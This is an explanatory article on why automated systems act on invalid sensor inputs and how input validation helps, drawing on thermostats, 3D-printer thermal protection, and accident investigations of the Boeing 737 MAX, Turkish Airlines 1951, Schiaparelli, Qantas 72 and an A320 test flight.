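# Automated naivety: why AI systems act on invalid inputs, and what input validation can do about it

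## What an invalid input is, and what it means to act on one

Automated naivety is the common tendency of automated systems to treat any input as a fact about the world, even when a sensor has failed, a file is missing or a number cannot be true. The term is a descriptive label rather than an established research term, and most work on the subject appears under other names. Accident researchers write about literal-minded automation, control engineers about sensor fault detection, and database and software engineers about data validation. The nearest field in machine learning is out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs unlike those in a model's training data.

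An invalid input is a value that does not carry the information the system relies on it for. The cause may be a fault, missing data, a delay, a wrong unit or deliberate falsification.

### A thermostat with a broken sensor

Suppose a homeowner sets a thermostat to 20 °C. Once a minute, the thermostat compares the measured temperature with that target and runs the heater if the measurement is lower. One evening, when the room is at 20 °C, the sensor fails and reads 5 °C from then on. The thermostat calculates a shortfall of 15 degrees and turns the heater on. The calculated shortfall is still 15 degrees when the room reaches 25 °C, and even at 35 °C, because the room can affect the decision only through the sensor, which no longer responds to it. The heater keeps running until it reaches its physical limit or somebody turns it off.

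A person in the room would suspect the thermometer long before that, because they can feel that the room is hot and they know that no room stays at exactly 5 °C through three hours of heating. The thermostat has only one temperature reading and one rule, and every part of it except the sensor works as designed.

The phrase "literal-minded" for such machines goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950; quoted from the revised edition of 1954) warned that a machine built to make decisions but unable to learn "will be completely literal-minded". He was worried about instructions carried out to the letter, not about failed sensors. His example is W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for a sum of money and receives exactly that sum as consolation for his son's death at the factory. Wiener did not expect learning to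 remove this danger, and he wrote that a machine that learns is in no way obliged to decide as its owners would have decided.

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) restates the idea in terms of a system's model of the world instead of its instructions. Literal-minded automation, in this version, cannot tell whether its model matches the world it is actually in, so it does the right thing for a different world. The thermostat fits this version better than Wiener's, since full heating is the correct response to a room at 5 °C. The difference matters in practice because Wiener advised examining the laws of a machine's action before trusting it with decisions, and an engineer who examined the thermostat's rule would find nothing wrong with it.

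Real thermostats have gone wrong in the opposite direction. When the batteries of some early "smart" models died, the houses became very cold. *You Call This Artificial “Intelligence”?*, part of a catalogue of AI failures by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists this case under the heading "Sensing is Believing". The same heading includes the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a faulty sensor indicated a stall that was not happening, and a phone that opened to anybody's fingerprint after its owner had fitted a three-dollar screen protector. The entries are a line or two each and don't show how often such failures happen. MITRE's explanation is that human senses back each other up, so that a person may smell smoke before seeing it, while an automated system has only the backups that somebody built into it.

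### From sensor to action

A complete system has five parts. A sensor turns a quantity into a number, and a check tests the number before anything else uses it. If the number passes, a decision rule selects an action and a motor, valve or heater carries it out. If the number fails, the system goes to its fallback, which is whatever it does after rejecting an input. Input validation means the check and the fallback together, and the thermostat above has neither.

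Desktop 3D printers have all five, and their makers and users discuss them in public. These printers melt plastic in a heated nozzle and measure its temperature with a thermistor, a component whose electrical resistance changes with heat. *Thermal Runaway*, a help page from the manufacturer Prusa, describes a more dangerous version of the thermostat's failure. If the thermistor works loose, the electronics receive a temperature reading that is too low, the heater compensates, and the printer may become a fire hazard. Prusa's fallback is to cut the power to the heaters.

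The simplest check for this is a range check. A configuration file posted in the forum thread *MPCNC Min Temp Errors (InstaKill)* switches the nozzle heater off at any reading below 5 °C or above 275 °C. A reading below 5 °C probably indicates a broken thermistor wire, according to the comment in the code. The lower limit is easy to implement and catches a common fault, but it can also cause a false alarm, which is the rejection of a valid input. A printer in an unheated garage at 3 °C would not start, even though its sensor reading was correct.

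A range check can't detect that a thermistor has fallen out. *Update Thermal Protection Documentation*, from the developers of the printer control program Marlin, explains that a fallen thermistor reports the room's air temperature. That reading is well within the permitted range, so the heater stays on. Detecting this fault requires a check on behaviour over time. If the heater is running and the measured temperature stays far below the target for too long, something is wrong, even if each reading is within range.

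Even then, the protection can miss a fault. The forum post *Potential bug in Thermal runaway protection. (keeps heating forever!)* describes a test in which a user took the thermistor out of the heating block, so that it read the room's 20.5 °C, and set the target to 25 °C. The heater ran at full power and no alarm came. With the target at 30 °C, the protection tripped after about 20 seconds. The check probably tolerates a shortfall of a few degrees, which it needs to do to avoid shutting down healthy heaters, and 4.5 degrees fell within that tolerance while 9.5 did not. This is a single report about a single machine, but every check with a threshold has some range in which it misses faults.

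### The kinds of fault

The fallen thermistor also shows why an invalid input is defined in terms of information rather than broken parts. The thermistor works and measures the air temperature correctly, but its reading is invalid because the program uses it as the nozzle temperature.

A sensor fault is a narrower kind of problem, in which a failure makes the sensor's own output wrong. The table lists the usual kinds, with invented readings for a thermostat set to 20 °C.

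| Sensor fault | Example | Effect on the heating |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, however warm the room becomes | The heater never stops |
| Constant offset (also "bias") | Always 3 degrees low: 17 °C in a room at 20 °C | The room settles at 23 °C |
| Slow drift | A further 0.1 degree low every month | The room is 3 degrees too warm after 30 months |
| Spike | 20.0, 20.1, −40.0, 20.1 | One minute of needless heating |
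| Dropout | 20.0, 20.1, then no reading at all | Depends on what the software puts in the gap; a zero means full heating |
| Stale reading | The 18 °C measured at noon, still in use at six, when the room is at 26 °C | The heater runs in a room that is already too warm |

You can't reliably judge how harmful a fault is by how odd it looks. The spike is the most conspicuous fault in the table, but it is nearly the least harmful for a thermostat, which gets another reading a minute later. A spike could do more harm in a system that takes an irreversible step on one reading. The drift never produces a strange number. A stuck value and a stale reading can look identical on a display. A time stamp on each measurement will reveal the stale reading but not the stuck value, because a stuck sensor keeps sending new measurements with the same wrong number.

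Other faults arise after a working sensor has taken a correct reading. Readings can go stale in a slow network as well as in the sensor. Units can also be mismatched. If the thermostat's target is 68 °F and a replacement sensor sends readings in Celsius, a comfortable room is reported as 20, and the heater will run until the room reaches 68 °C. If the file with the week's target temperatures goes missing and the program uses zero instead, the house cools towards freezing. Placeholder values that programmers add for testing can cause faults too. Marlin includes a dummy sensor setting that always reads 25 °C, which its developers say never to use on a production machine. If someone left it on, the controller would have a stuck input even though no part was broken.

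Practitioners list more failure modes than any tidy classification does. *Thermal safety testing*, a forum thread that collects failure modes for one heater and one thermistor, lists a thermistor that is shorted, disconnected, intermittent, partly fallen off, wired to the wrong heater, or cooled by a fan more than the heater is. In several of these cases the sensor itself is fine. The thread also lists a failed transistor that leaves the heater permanently on. No test of the input can help with that failure, because the decision to switch the heater off no longer has any effect.

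### Noise, unfamiliar inputs and falsified ones

Three other things are easy to confuse with invalid inputs. The first is noise, the small random scatter in every measurement. A healthy thermometer in a room at 20 °C may give 19.8, 20.1 and 20.0, and each reading still shows that the room is at about 20 °C. Averaging reduces noise. If single readings scatter by 0.2 degrees and their errors are independent, the average of 16 readings scatters by 0.2/√16, or 0.05 degrees. Averaging does not reduce an offset, so if a thousand readings are all 3 degrees low, their average is too.

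An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data used to build a model, but it may still be valid. If a heatwave brings a bedroom to 41 °C for the first time, the reading is unprecedented but correct. Zhang, Meratnia and Havinga (2010), in *Outlier Detection Techniques for Wireless Sensor Networks*, attribute readings that depart from the normal pattern to noise and errors, real events, or malicious attacks. An unusual reading alone doesn't show which of these caused it. A sensor placed in a forest to detect fires may suddenly read 80 °C because it has broken or because there is a fire, so a program that discards unusual values would also discard real fire warnings.

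An invalid input that looks ordinary is more dangerous than the converse. Traction Heroes' podcast episode *Automation Complacency* (2026) retells the story of the cruise liner *Royal Majesty*, which was sailing from Bermuda to Boston in the spring of 1995 under an automated navigation system that took its position from GPS satellites. An hour into the voyage, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The system went on giving positions, and over more than thirty hours the ship drifted nearly twenty miles off its route. No individual position looked wrong. The case also weakens the claim that a person would suspect the thermometer, because a mate on watch failed to find a buoy that the ship was due to pass and assumed that it was there and he had missed it.

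A falsified input is invalid by the definition above, but it needs separate treatment because somebody chose it. *A Taxonomy of Sensor Network Anomalies and Their Detection Approaches* separates natural faults from malicious behaviour for this reason, and notes that a sensor under an attacker's control can inject false readings into a network. A broken wire produces the same reading whatever the check is, but an attacker who knows that the system rejects anything below 5 °C will send 12 °C. Wiener writes that a scientist may be naive, even deliberately so, because nature does not change its policy to frustrate him. Checks against sensor faults similarly assume that the source of the error will not adapt to them, and that assumption fails when the source is an attacker.

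Software testers use the word "invalid" in another sense, which can mislead readers who move between the fields. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) call a test input invalid if it breaks the assumptions under which the system is supposed to work. In one of their examples, an autopilot must reach a given altitude within 500 seconds, and it fails if the pilot holds the nose down and gives almost no throttle for the first 300 seconds. Every value in that test could be a true record of what the pilot is doing, but the aircraft cannot climb that way. Their work still applies to the sensor problem, because they count inaccurate sensor data among the sources of invalid inputs that a system needs safeguards against. They also observe that the assumptions about a system's surroundings are often not fully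 known, yet whoever writes a check has to put those assumptions into numbers.

### Redundancy, voting and fallback

A plausibility check, or sanity check, tests whether a value could be true. It may compare the value with physical limits, as the 5 °C floor does, or with the value's own recent history. For example, the printer user quoted above found jumps of almost 10 °C within one second in the log of an earlier failed print, faster than one would expect a heated block of metal to change temperature. A check may also compare the value with readings from other sensors, which requires redundancy, meaning more than one source for the same quantity.

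A thermostat with two thermometers, one reading 20 °C and the other 5 °C, can detect that something is wrong but not which reading to trust. A third thermometer makes it possible to take a majority vote or use the middle value. If the readings are 20.1, 20.3 and 5.0, the middle value is 20.1, and the broken sensor has no effect on the heating. The average would be 15.1, and the heater would come on.

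Voting fails when one cause makes several sensors wrong in the same way, which engineers call a common-mode fault. Three thermometers on the same sunlit wall will give similar readings that are all too high. The usual defence is to use several sources that differ in design. MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021) gives the example of airliners with three independent flight computers, each containing three processors from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's design does not affect all the processors.

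Once a check has rejected an input, whether the rejection does any good depends on the fallback. The thermostat could substitute a value, such as the last reading that passed. It could also reduce its function by heating for only ten minutes in every hour, hand over to a person by sounding an alarm, or stop. For a printer, stopping is nearly always right, since the worst result is a spoiled print. Stopping the heating in a house in January may lead to burst pipes, and an aircraft in flight cannot safely stop.

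Some designs limit the action as well as testing the input. In *Thermal Runaway?*, a reply to a livestreamed test of its printers, Bambu Lab states that passive hardware protection keeps the machine safe even if the thermistor comes out and the software protection fails at the same moment. This is the manufacturer's own claim, but the principle is sound, because a wrong reading cannot make a heater exceed a safe temperature if the hardware physically prevents it.

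## Accidents in which nothing checked the input

Some of the most detailed accounts of automated systems acting on invalid inputs come from aircraft and spacecraft crashes, because these vehicles record their sensor readings and commands, and official investigators go through the recordings second by second. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 and the loss of the Mars lander Schiaparelli each involved software acting on a single false value that other instruments on board contradicted.

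### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both aircraft, a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. The *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US Federal Aviation Administration [FAA], 2020) explains how MCAS worked and how Boeing changed it.

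The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the aircraft is close to a stall, the engines make the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. To fix this, Boeing added software, called MCAS, that tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when the angle of attack is high. The tilt lowers the nose and makes the column heavier to pull. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the aircraft stalls if it becomes too large. A small vane on the side of the fuselage measures it. MCAS operates only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

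On both flights, one vane gave a falsely high angle, and neither aircraft was near a stall when MCAS began to act. The Lion Air vane was a replacement with a constant offset, because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. Nobody noticed the error during the repair, and Indonesian investigators could not establish that mechanics had properly done the required installation test. The Ethiopian investigation was still open when the FAA published its summary, so the FAA relied on preliminary and interim findings for that crash.

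MCAS responded to the high reading as designed. It moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, so a full command took about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it and trim the nose back up with a switch on the control wheel. But releasing the switch reset the function, and if the reading was still high, a new command followed five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser further by a fixed amount, regardless of where it already was. If MCAS moved the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot took back 1.5, the stabiliser would be 4 degrees further nose-down after four rounds. According to the FAA, several commands could move the stabiliser so far that the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

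The reset rule makes sense if the vane is right, because a pilot who trims during a real approach to a stall may still need help afterwards. When the reading was false, each correction by the pilots led to another nose-down command. Their repeated trimming in the opposite direction was evidence that the input was wrong, but the software had no rule for treating it as evidence.

The second vane, on the other side of the fuselage, provided more direct evidence, but MCAS did not use it. Boeing had intended a cockpit message, AOA DISAGREE, to appear on every MAX when the two vanes' readings differed. The message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display. Comparing the two readings before each command would have caught the fault.

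### Why the safety assessment accepted one vane

How much redundancy a function needs depends on how much harm its failure could do. Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", a category below "catastrophic". That rating depended on Boeing's assumption, which the FAA accepted, that a crew would react to an unexpected activation within three seconds. On that assumption, a false vane reading would cause a short disturbance and a second vane would add little. The assessment in effect relied on the pilots to check the input, even though most did not know MCAS existed.

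Boeing also expanded MCAS after engineers first assessed it. The early concept covered manoeuvres with both a high angle of attack and high g-forces, so a faulty vane alone could not have triggered it. Boeing later extended MCAS to slow flight at normal g-forces, which left the vane as the only trigger. It also let MCAS move the stabiliser about four times as far as the original safety document stated. The FAA did not do a new safety analysis of these changes. An international panel later found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during certification, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

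This history suggests that the single vane resulted from several decisions that nobody considered together, rather than from one bad decision. A single vane may have been defensible when the function was weak and had a second trigger. It was no longer defensible once the function became stronger and lost that trigger, but the earlier approval stayed in place. The FAA now requires that safe flight after a foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure, which rules out the assumption that had justified the single vane.

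### What the redesign does when the vanes disagree

In the redesign that the FAA approved in November 2020, each flight control computer receives both vane readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight, along with a related function that adjusts the stabiliser for speed, and turns on a warning light for the crew. The software does not choose between the readings, because there are only two. The aircraft can do without MCAS because airliners rarely fly near the conditions it is meant for.

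Boeing set the threshold at 5.5 degrees because working vanes also give different readings. They have mechanical tolerances, and air flows differently past the two sides of the fuselage during some manoeuvres. With this threshold, a vane that reads 5 degrees too high still passes the check.

When the readings are close enough to pass, the software takes the middle value of the left vane's reading, the right vane's reading and its own previous result. Suppose one vane reads a steady 4 degrees, the other swings between 2 and 6, and the previous result was 4. The middle value is 4 every time, so the swinging vane has no effect.

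The FAA also distinguishes two kinds of vane failure that the older electronics treated differently. If a wire breaks or short-circuits, the unit that passes on the reading detects the electrical fault and stops marking the value as valid. If the vane is bent or miscalibrated, the circuit still works, so the unit marks the wrong angle as valid. The FAA calls this "valid erroneous" data. The Lion Air fault was in the calibration, so a check of the wiring could not detect it.

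The redesigned MCAS can still depend on a single vane, because it continues to run on one if the electronics detect that the other has failed electrically. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, but that reasoning would not cover a common-mode fault, such as a flock of birds damaging both vanes. Boeing also limited what MCAS can do, which would reduce the harm from a false reading that passed every check. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises above its threshold, and the pilots' trim switch no longer resets it. It also stops moving the stabiliser while the crew still has enough control through the column.

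The AOA DISAGREE message now works on every aircraft, but its threshold is a 10-degree difference lasting more than 10 seconds. If the vanes were 7 degrees apart, MCAS would shut down without the message appearing. An FAA directive requires airlines to adopt both the new flight control software and the display update, as the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* explains. Comparing sensors does not guarantee safety. Qantas flight 72 and Air France flight 447 both had accidents even though each aircraft had three sources for the same quantity.

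### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed into a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam Schiphol. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

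The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by reflecting radio waves off the ground. During the approach, the left one gave a height of −8 feet. The aircraft was at about 2,000 feet when this false height took effect. The left altimeter's readings had been wrong since the aircraft climbed through about 400 feet after taking off from Istanbul, according to SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*.

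The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, took its height from the left altimeter. Just before touchdown in an automatic landing, it enters a mode called "retard flare" and cuts the thrust to idle. It normally does so below 27 feet, and the altimeter's reading of −8 feet met that condition. The remaining conditions were also met, since the flaps were far enough out for a landing and the aircraft had begun its final descent, and the autothrottle cut the thrust to idle.

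The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, which was correct, and kept following the path to the runway. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to maintain lift. One part of the automation was carrying out a landing while the other was still flying an approach, and both were behaving correctly for the height they had received.

AeroSafety World (2010), an aviation safety magazine, gives the timing. The throttles went to idle between 10:24:09 and 10:24:23. At 10:25:23, as the aircraft passed 750 feet, its speed dropped below the selected 144 knots. Twenty-four seconds later, at 460 feet, the control column began to shake to warn of an approaching stall. The first officer pushed the throttle levers forward, but the autothrottle was still on and pulled them back to idle. By the time the crew set full thrust, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft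 had stalled and was at about 350 feet, too low to recover.

Plenty of information contradicted the faulty reading. The right altimeter was correct, and so was the pressure altimeter, which works out altitude from air pressure. More than ten minutes before the crash, at about 8,000 feet, the same fault had also set off a horn that normally warns pilots that they are about to land without the wheels down. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Board, points out that the crew's manual did not mention that a faulty radio altimeter could set off the horn.

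Comparing the two radio altimeters would have caught the fault, because their readings differed by about 2,000 feet. The pressure altimeter could then have shown which one was wrong. The system could have responded by disconnecting the autothrottle and sounding an alarm, leaving the pilots to control the thrust. A simple lower limit on height might not have caught the fault, because radio altimeters on airliners can correctly read a few feet below zero when the aircraft is on the ground.

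According to Dekker, the autothrottle on 737s of this generation built before 2005 did not compare its altimeter reading with the other altimeter's. He also writes that the right altimeter did not supply the autothrottle at all, whereas the Dutch Safety Board writes that the autothrottle would have switched to it if the left system had detected its own error. This disagreement does not matter for flight 1951, because the left system classed −8 feet as a correct reading and nothing triggered a switch. On either account, the autothrottle accepted an apparently valid signal without any test of the height itself, much as happened with the miscalibrated vane on the Lion Air aircraft.

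Boeing already knew about part of the problem. In 2004 it added a warning to a guide that crews consult before departure, telling them not to use the autopilot or autothrottle associated with an inoperative radio altimeter for approach and landing. The warning helped only if somebody knew before the flight that the altimeter had failed. After the crash, the Board asked whether the rule should also apply in flight. Boeing replied that an in-flight checklist has to start from a failure that the crew can readily identify, and this one produced no alert. That is reasonable for checklists, but the gap in the design was that no check detected the fault, so the crew had no cue to start a procedure. The Board maintained that Boeing should have informed pilots in 2004.

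In his case study of the crash, the pilot James Albright reports that Boeing knew a faulty altimeter could close the throttles in flight and reasoned that the cockpit had enough warnings to alert the crew. If so, Boeing relied on pilots to catch a bad input, as it did years later with the MAX. Dekker criticises the advice Boeing issued after the accident for telling crews to watch the automation more closely while still leaving a way for one failed sensor to cause an accident.

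### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent the Schiaparelli lander to Mars to test entry, descent and landing for a later mission. It crashed there on 19 October 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the findings of the inquiry board, which Tolker-Nielsen chaired as ESA's inspector general.

The trouble began when the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound. The capsule swung back and forth about two and a half times a second, and on one axis it turned faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor set a flag to mark this saturation, and while the flag was set, the navigation software treated the capsule as turning at the maximum measurable rate in one direction.

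Software works out a vehicle's orientation by adding up its rotation over time, so a steady 100 degrees per second for half a second makes 50 degrees. Schiaparelli was swinging, so most of its real rotation cancelled out, but the assumed constant rotation kept adding up. The engineers expected the flag to stay set for 15 milliseconds. It stayed set for about one second, according to an ESA statement that Lakdawalla (2016) quotes, and the orientation error reached about 165 degrees. At that average rate, 15 milliseconds would have produced an error of about 2.5 degrees.

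In reality, the capsule was soon hanging almost steadily beneath its parachute, with its underside towards the ground. The software had it nearly upside down. The error did no immediate harm, and the heat shield separated on schedule. The radar then came on and correctly measured the distance to the surface. To turn that distance into an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's estimated angle from the vertical:

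altitude = distance × cos(angle)

When the angle is close to zero, its cosine is about 1, so the altitude is close to the measured distance. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a measured distance of 4 kilometres would become an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres, which is below ground.

That altitude met the condition for releasing the parachute, which required the lander to be below a certain height. The thrusters then fired, but a separate rule shut them off when the lander's energy was below a threshold. Per kilogram, the energy of a falling vehicle is gh + v²/2, where g is gravity (about 3.7 metres per second squared on Mars), h is altitude and v is speed. If h were −3,700 metres and v were 80 metres per second, the two terms would be about −13,700 and 3,200 joules, and their sum would be far below any sensible threshold for a landing. The software shut the thrusters off after 3 seconds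 instead of the expected 30, as ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports, and switched on the equipment meant for use on the ground. The lander was still about 3.7 kilometres up, and it hit the surface 34 seconds later at about 150 metres per second (540 kilometres an hour).

Several facts available on board contradicted the computed orientation and altitude. The radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the lander had been upside down. The computed altitude had dropped from kilometres above the surface to a negative value within about a second. According to the inquiry, the accelerometers could also have served as a cross-check.

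Tolker-Nielsen writes that nothing checked whether the altitude was plausible, and nothing checked the orientation either. The board recommended sanity checks for later missions. For example, altitude must not be negative or fall from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. Downward acceleration during the final descent must not exceed gravity, and the measurements should roughly follow the timeline planned before the flight. Most of these checks need only a line or two of code, and the check for negative altitude would have caught the error.

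Schiaparelli did have one relevant check, which compared the radar measurements with those from the navigation system. It detected a disagreement that lasted more than five seconds. The software then used the radar anyway, as its designers had specified. They had considered only the possibility that the radar was wrong, and they reasoned that the lander could not land without it. In fact the radar was right and the orientation was wrong, so the software combined a correct measurement with the false orientation that had caused the disagreement.

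A test for negative altitude would also have needed a better fallback, because a lander in mid-descent still needs data to fly on. The board believed that Schiaparelli might have landed even after the error, perhaps by using the radar to work out which way was down. That would have required a backup mode that nobody had written, so whether it could have landed is less certain than whether a simple check would have detected the fault.

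The missing checks go back to simulation and procurement. The computer model of the parachute left out some of the violent motion that occurs at supersonic speed, so engineers did not expect the sensor to saturate. NASA's more detailed model later produced saturation in a significant number of runs. When the project accepted the sensor, nobody measured how long the flag lasted, and nobody tested the sensor's behaviour under saturation afterwards. The project had also given up redundant electronics for lack of money, and the pressure to meet the 2016 launch window encouraged shortcuts in fault detection.

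### Hand-written rules and trained models

All of these controllers followed rules that engineers had written by hand, unlike a trained model, whose behaviour comes from examples. ESA software specialists concluded that Schiaparelli's program had performed as expected from its specification, and even the one programming error they found had come from the specification. With hand-written code, investigators can identify the calculation that produced a negative altitude and state what test should have followed it. A trained model may combine its inputs in thousands of internal numbers, few of which represent anything as recognisable as altitude, so there is often no obvious place inside it for such a test.

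The lessons about inputs still apply, because they concern what happens before the decision. Any kind of program can receive a wrong number that is in the right format, on time and labelled as valid. A second sensor helps only if its readings affect the decision. A model could also have learned from its training examples that certain readings contradict each other, but that would depend on the examples and need testing.

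### What accident reports can show

Accident reports give their strongest evidence about what caused a failure, because investigators can test rival explanations against several independent records. A simple count of failures can't separate the faults that contributed to an accident from those that were merely present, and few other kinds of evidence can. The Schiaparelli board, for example, ruled out a broken rotation sensor by reconstructing the capsule's rotation from the accelerometers and finding that the result agreed with the sensor. Tests after the flight also showed that a programming error in the sign of the rotation rate had made no difference to the outcome.

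The reports are weaker on why people acted as they did. The Dutch Safety Board and Dekker studied the same crash but gave very different weight to the crew's monitoring of the airspeed. Dekker also warns that hindsight makes the few critical pieces of data stand out from everything else that was going on at the time.

His warning about pilots also applies to missing checks. After the Schiaparelli crash, anybody could see that software should reject a negative altitude, but engineers designing the system had many signals to consider, each of which could fail in several ways, and every extra check risked a false alarm. A report can show convincingly that a check would have caught a particular fault. It is harder to show that a reasonable engineer would have chosen that check in advance, unless a similar fault had already occurred.

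Similar faults had often occurred before, and the reports mention them only because a crash followed. The chairman of the Dutch Safety Board said that the altimeter problem had arisen twice in the previous eight landings, according to DW's *Authorities Cite Faulty Altimeter as Cause of Amsterdam Plane Crash*. The Lion Air aircraft also had a faulty vane reading on its previous flight, but the crew switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. According to the Schiaparelli inquiry, if the saturation flag had lasted 15 milliseconds as expected, the landing would probably have succeeded and the weak fault detection would probably never have come to light.

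How often a safeguard works can't be judged from a handful of such cases. The FAA concluded from the earlier Lion Air flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could handle it using existing procedures. But that flight was a single success, and the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. The second MAX crashed about four months after the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews what to do.

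The larger gap is that accident reports leave out successful checks. Suppose one fleet gets 10,000 invalid inputs and its checks catch all but ten, while another fleet has no checks and gets ten invalid inputs. If every missed input leads to a crash, both fleets have ten accidents, and a reader of the reports couldn't tell them apart. The reports also leave out most false alarms, since an unnecessary shutdown rarely leads to a crash. On the redesigned 737 MAX, a disagreement between the vanes produces a warning light and a maintenance record. To estimate how well the check works, somebody would have to collect those records across the fleet and find out which of the rejected readings were really wrong.

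## Accidents in which a check existed and failed

MCAS used the reading from one angle-of-attack vane without comparing it with anything. Many Airbus airliners carry three of these vanes, and their flight computers compare the readings many times a second. The comparisons nearly always work, but people have been hurt and killed in aircraft whose software did test its inputs.

### Qantas flight 72

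On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when it pitched nose-down twice within three minutes. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were sitting without their seat belts fastened when the first dive began.

The A330 has three air data units, which process the readings from the vanes and other sensors and pass the results to the flight computers. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), one unit began sending short spikes of wrong values. It had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. The true angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees, but the flight recorder shows false values of 50.6 degrees, which is what a computer gets when it reads the digital code for an altitude of 37,012 feet as an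 angle.

The flight computers compared the three angles every 40 milliseconds. If one differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, they rejected its source unit for the rest of the flight. A false angle could do harm in less than a second, so the computers also had a filter for spikes. As soon as the reading from vane 1 or vane 2 strayed too far from the middle value, they used the last good value instead of current readings for 1.2 seconds.

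When the 1.2 seconds were over, the computer used the average of vanes 1 and 2 once without comparing it with anything. This was safe after any single disturbance, because one that lasted less than a second would already be over, and a longer one would already have made the computer reject the unit. The filter failed when two short spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. The second spike began during the first hold, so it did not start a new one.

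The table shows the first dive as Airbus reconstructed it in simulations for the investigation.

| Time since the first spike began | Vane 1 | What the flight computer did | Angle it used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 s | 2.3° | Averaged vanes 1 and 2 | 2.3° |
| 0 s | First spike begins | Detected the deviation and started the hold | 2.3° |
| Less than 1 s | First spike ends | Continued the hold; did not reject the unit | 2.3° |
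| 1.2 s | Second spike, 50.6° | Ended the hold and averaged vanes 1 and 2 unchecked | About 26° |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | Went on using the average | About 26° |
| After 1.6 s | 2.3° | Let the value return only gradually | Falling from 26° |

The 26 degrees is the average of 50.6 and 2.3. In response, the stall protection moved the elevators 4 degrees nose-down, and a function that counteracts a tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' control sticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The recorder did not capture every spike, so the exact timing is an inference. But the simulation reproduced the 10 degrees of elevator movement that the recorder captured, and other simulations ruled out turbulence and the pilots' inputs as the cause.

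Other safeguards also failed to help. The computers normally limited how fast the angle they used could change, which reduced the effect of sudden errors. This limit did not apply to the first value after a hold, so the false angle took effect at once, and the limit then slowed the return to the true angle. The computers would also have switched off the stall protection if the angle in use had been outside the range −10 to +30 degrees. The false reading of 50.6 degrees was outside this range, but averaging it with a correct reading produced a value inside it.

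Using the middle value of the three vanes would have prevented the dive, since the middle of 50.6, 2.3 and roughly 2.3 is about 2.3. The A330 used the middle value for most other quantities. Its designers made an exception for the angle of attack because vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong in the same way, which makes the middle value wrong even if vane 1, on the left, is correct. Averaging one vane from each side reduced that problem but needed its own protection against spikes, and the gap was in that protection.

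Redundant computers did not prevent the dives either. Each flight computer has two channels that do the same calculations and compare results. Separate teams wrote the software for the channels from one specification. About two seconds after the first dive began, this comparison stopped the first computer from controlling the elevators. The computer that replaced it ran the same algorithm and commanded a second dive 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the first. Having separate teams write the software can protect against a programming mistake but not against a gap in the shared specification.

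Airbus redesigned the algorithm. The ATSB describes the old one as generally very effective. In more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, Qantas 72 was the only known case in which this gap caused a dive. Testing is unlikely to reveal a fault that rare unless somebody thinks to test the pattern that triggers it.

### When two vanes agree on the wrong angle

Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, on 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea off the south coast of France, killing all seven people on board. The crew of flight 888T were checking the aircraft's systems before XL Airways Germany returned it to its owner at the end of a lease, according to *Information Sheet I* from BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. Before the flight, somebody had rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly shielding the sensor vanes. Water got into at least two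 of the three sensors and froze in flight, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the investigation.

The crew slowed the aircraft to check its behaviour at low speed, but the automatic stall protection did not activate when they would have expected it to. As an aircraft slows in level flight, its angle of attack must rise, but the frozen vanes could not turn to measure the change. According to *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, the blockage of two of the three sensors left the protection inoperative. A false reading thus suppressed an intervention the crew were relying on, unlike in the MAX crashes, where the intervention was unneeded. The crew's lack of training for such check flights also contributed, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and they were flying the test at a relatively low altitude.

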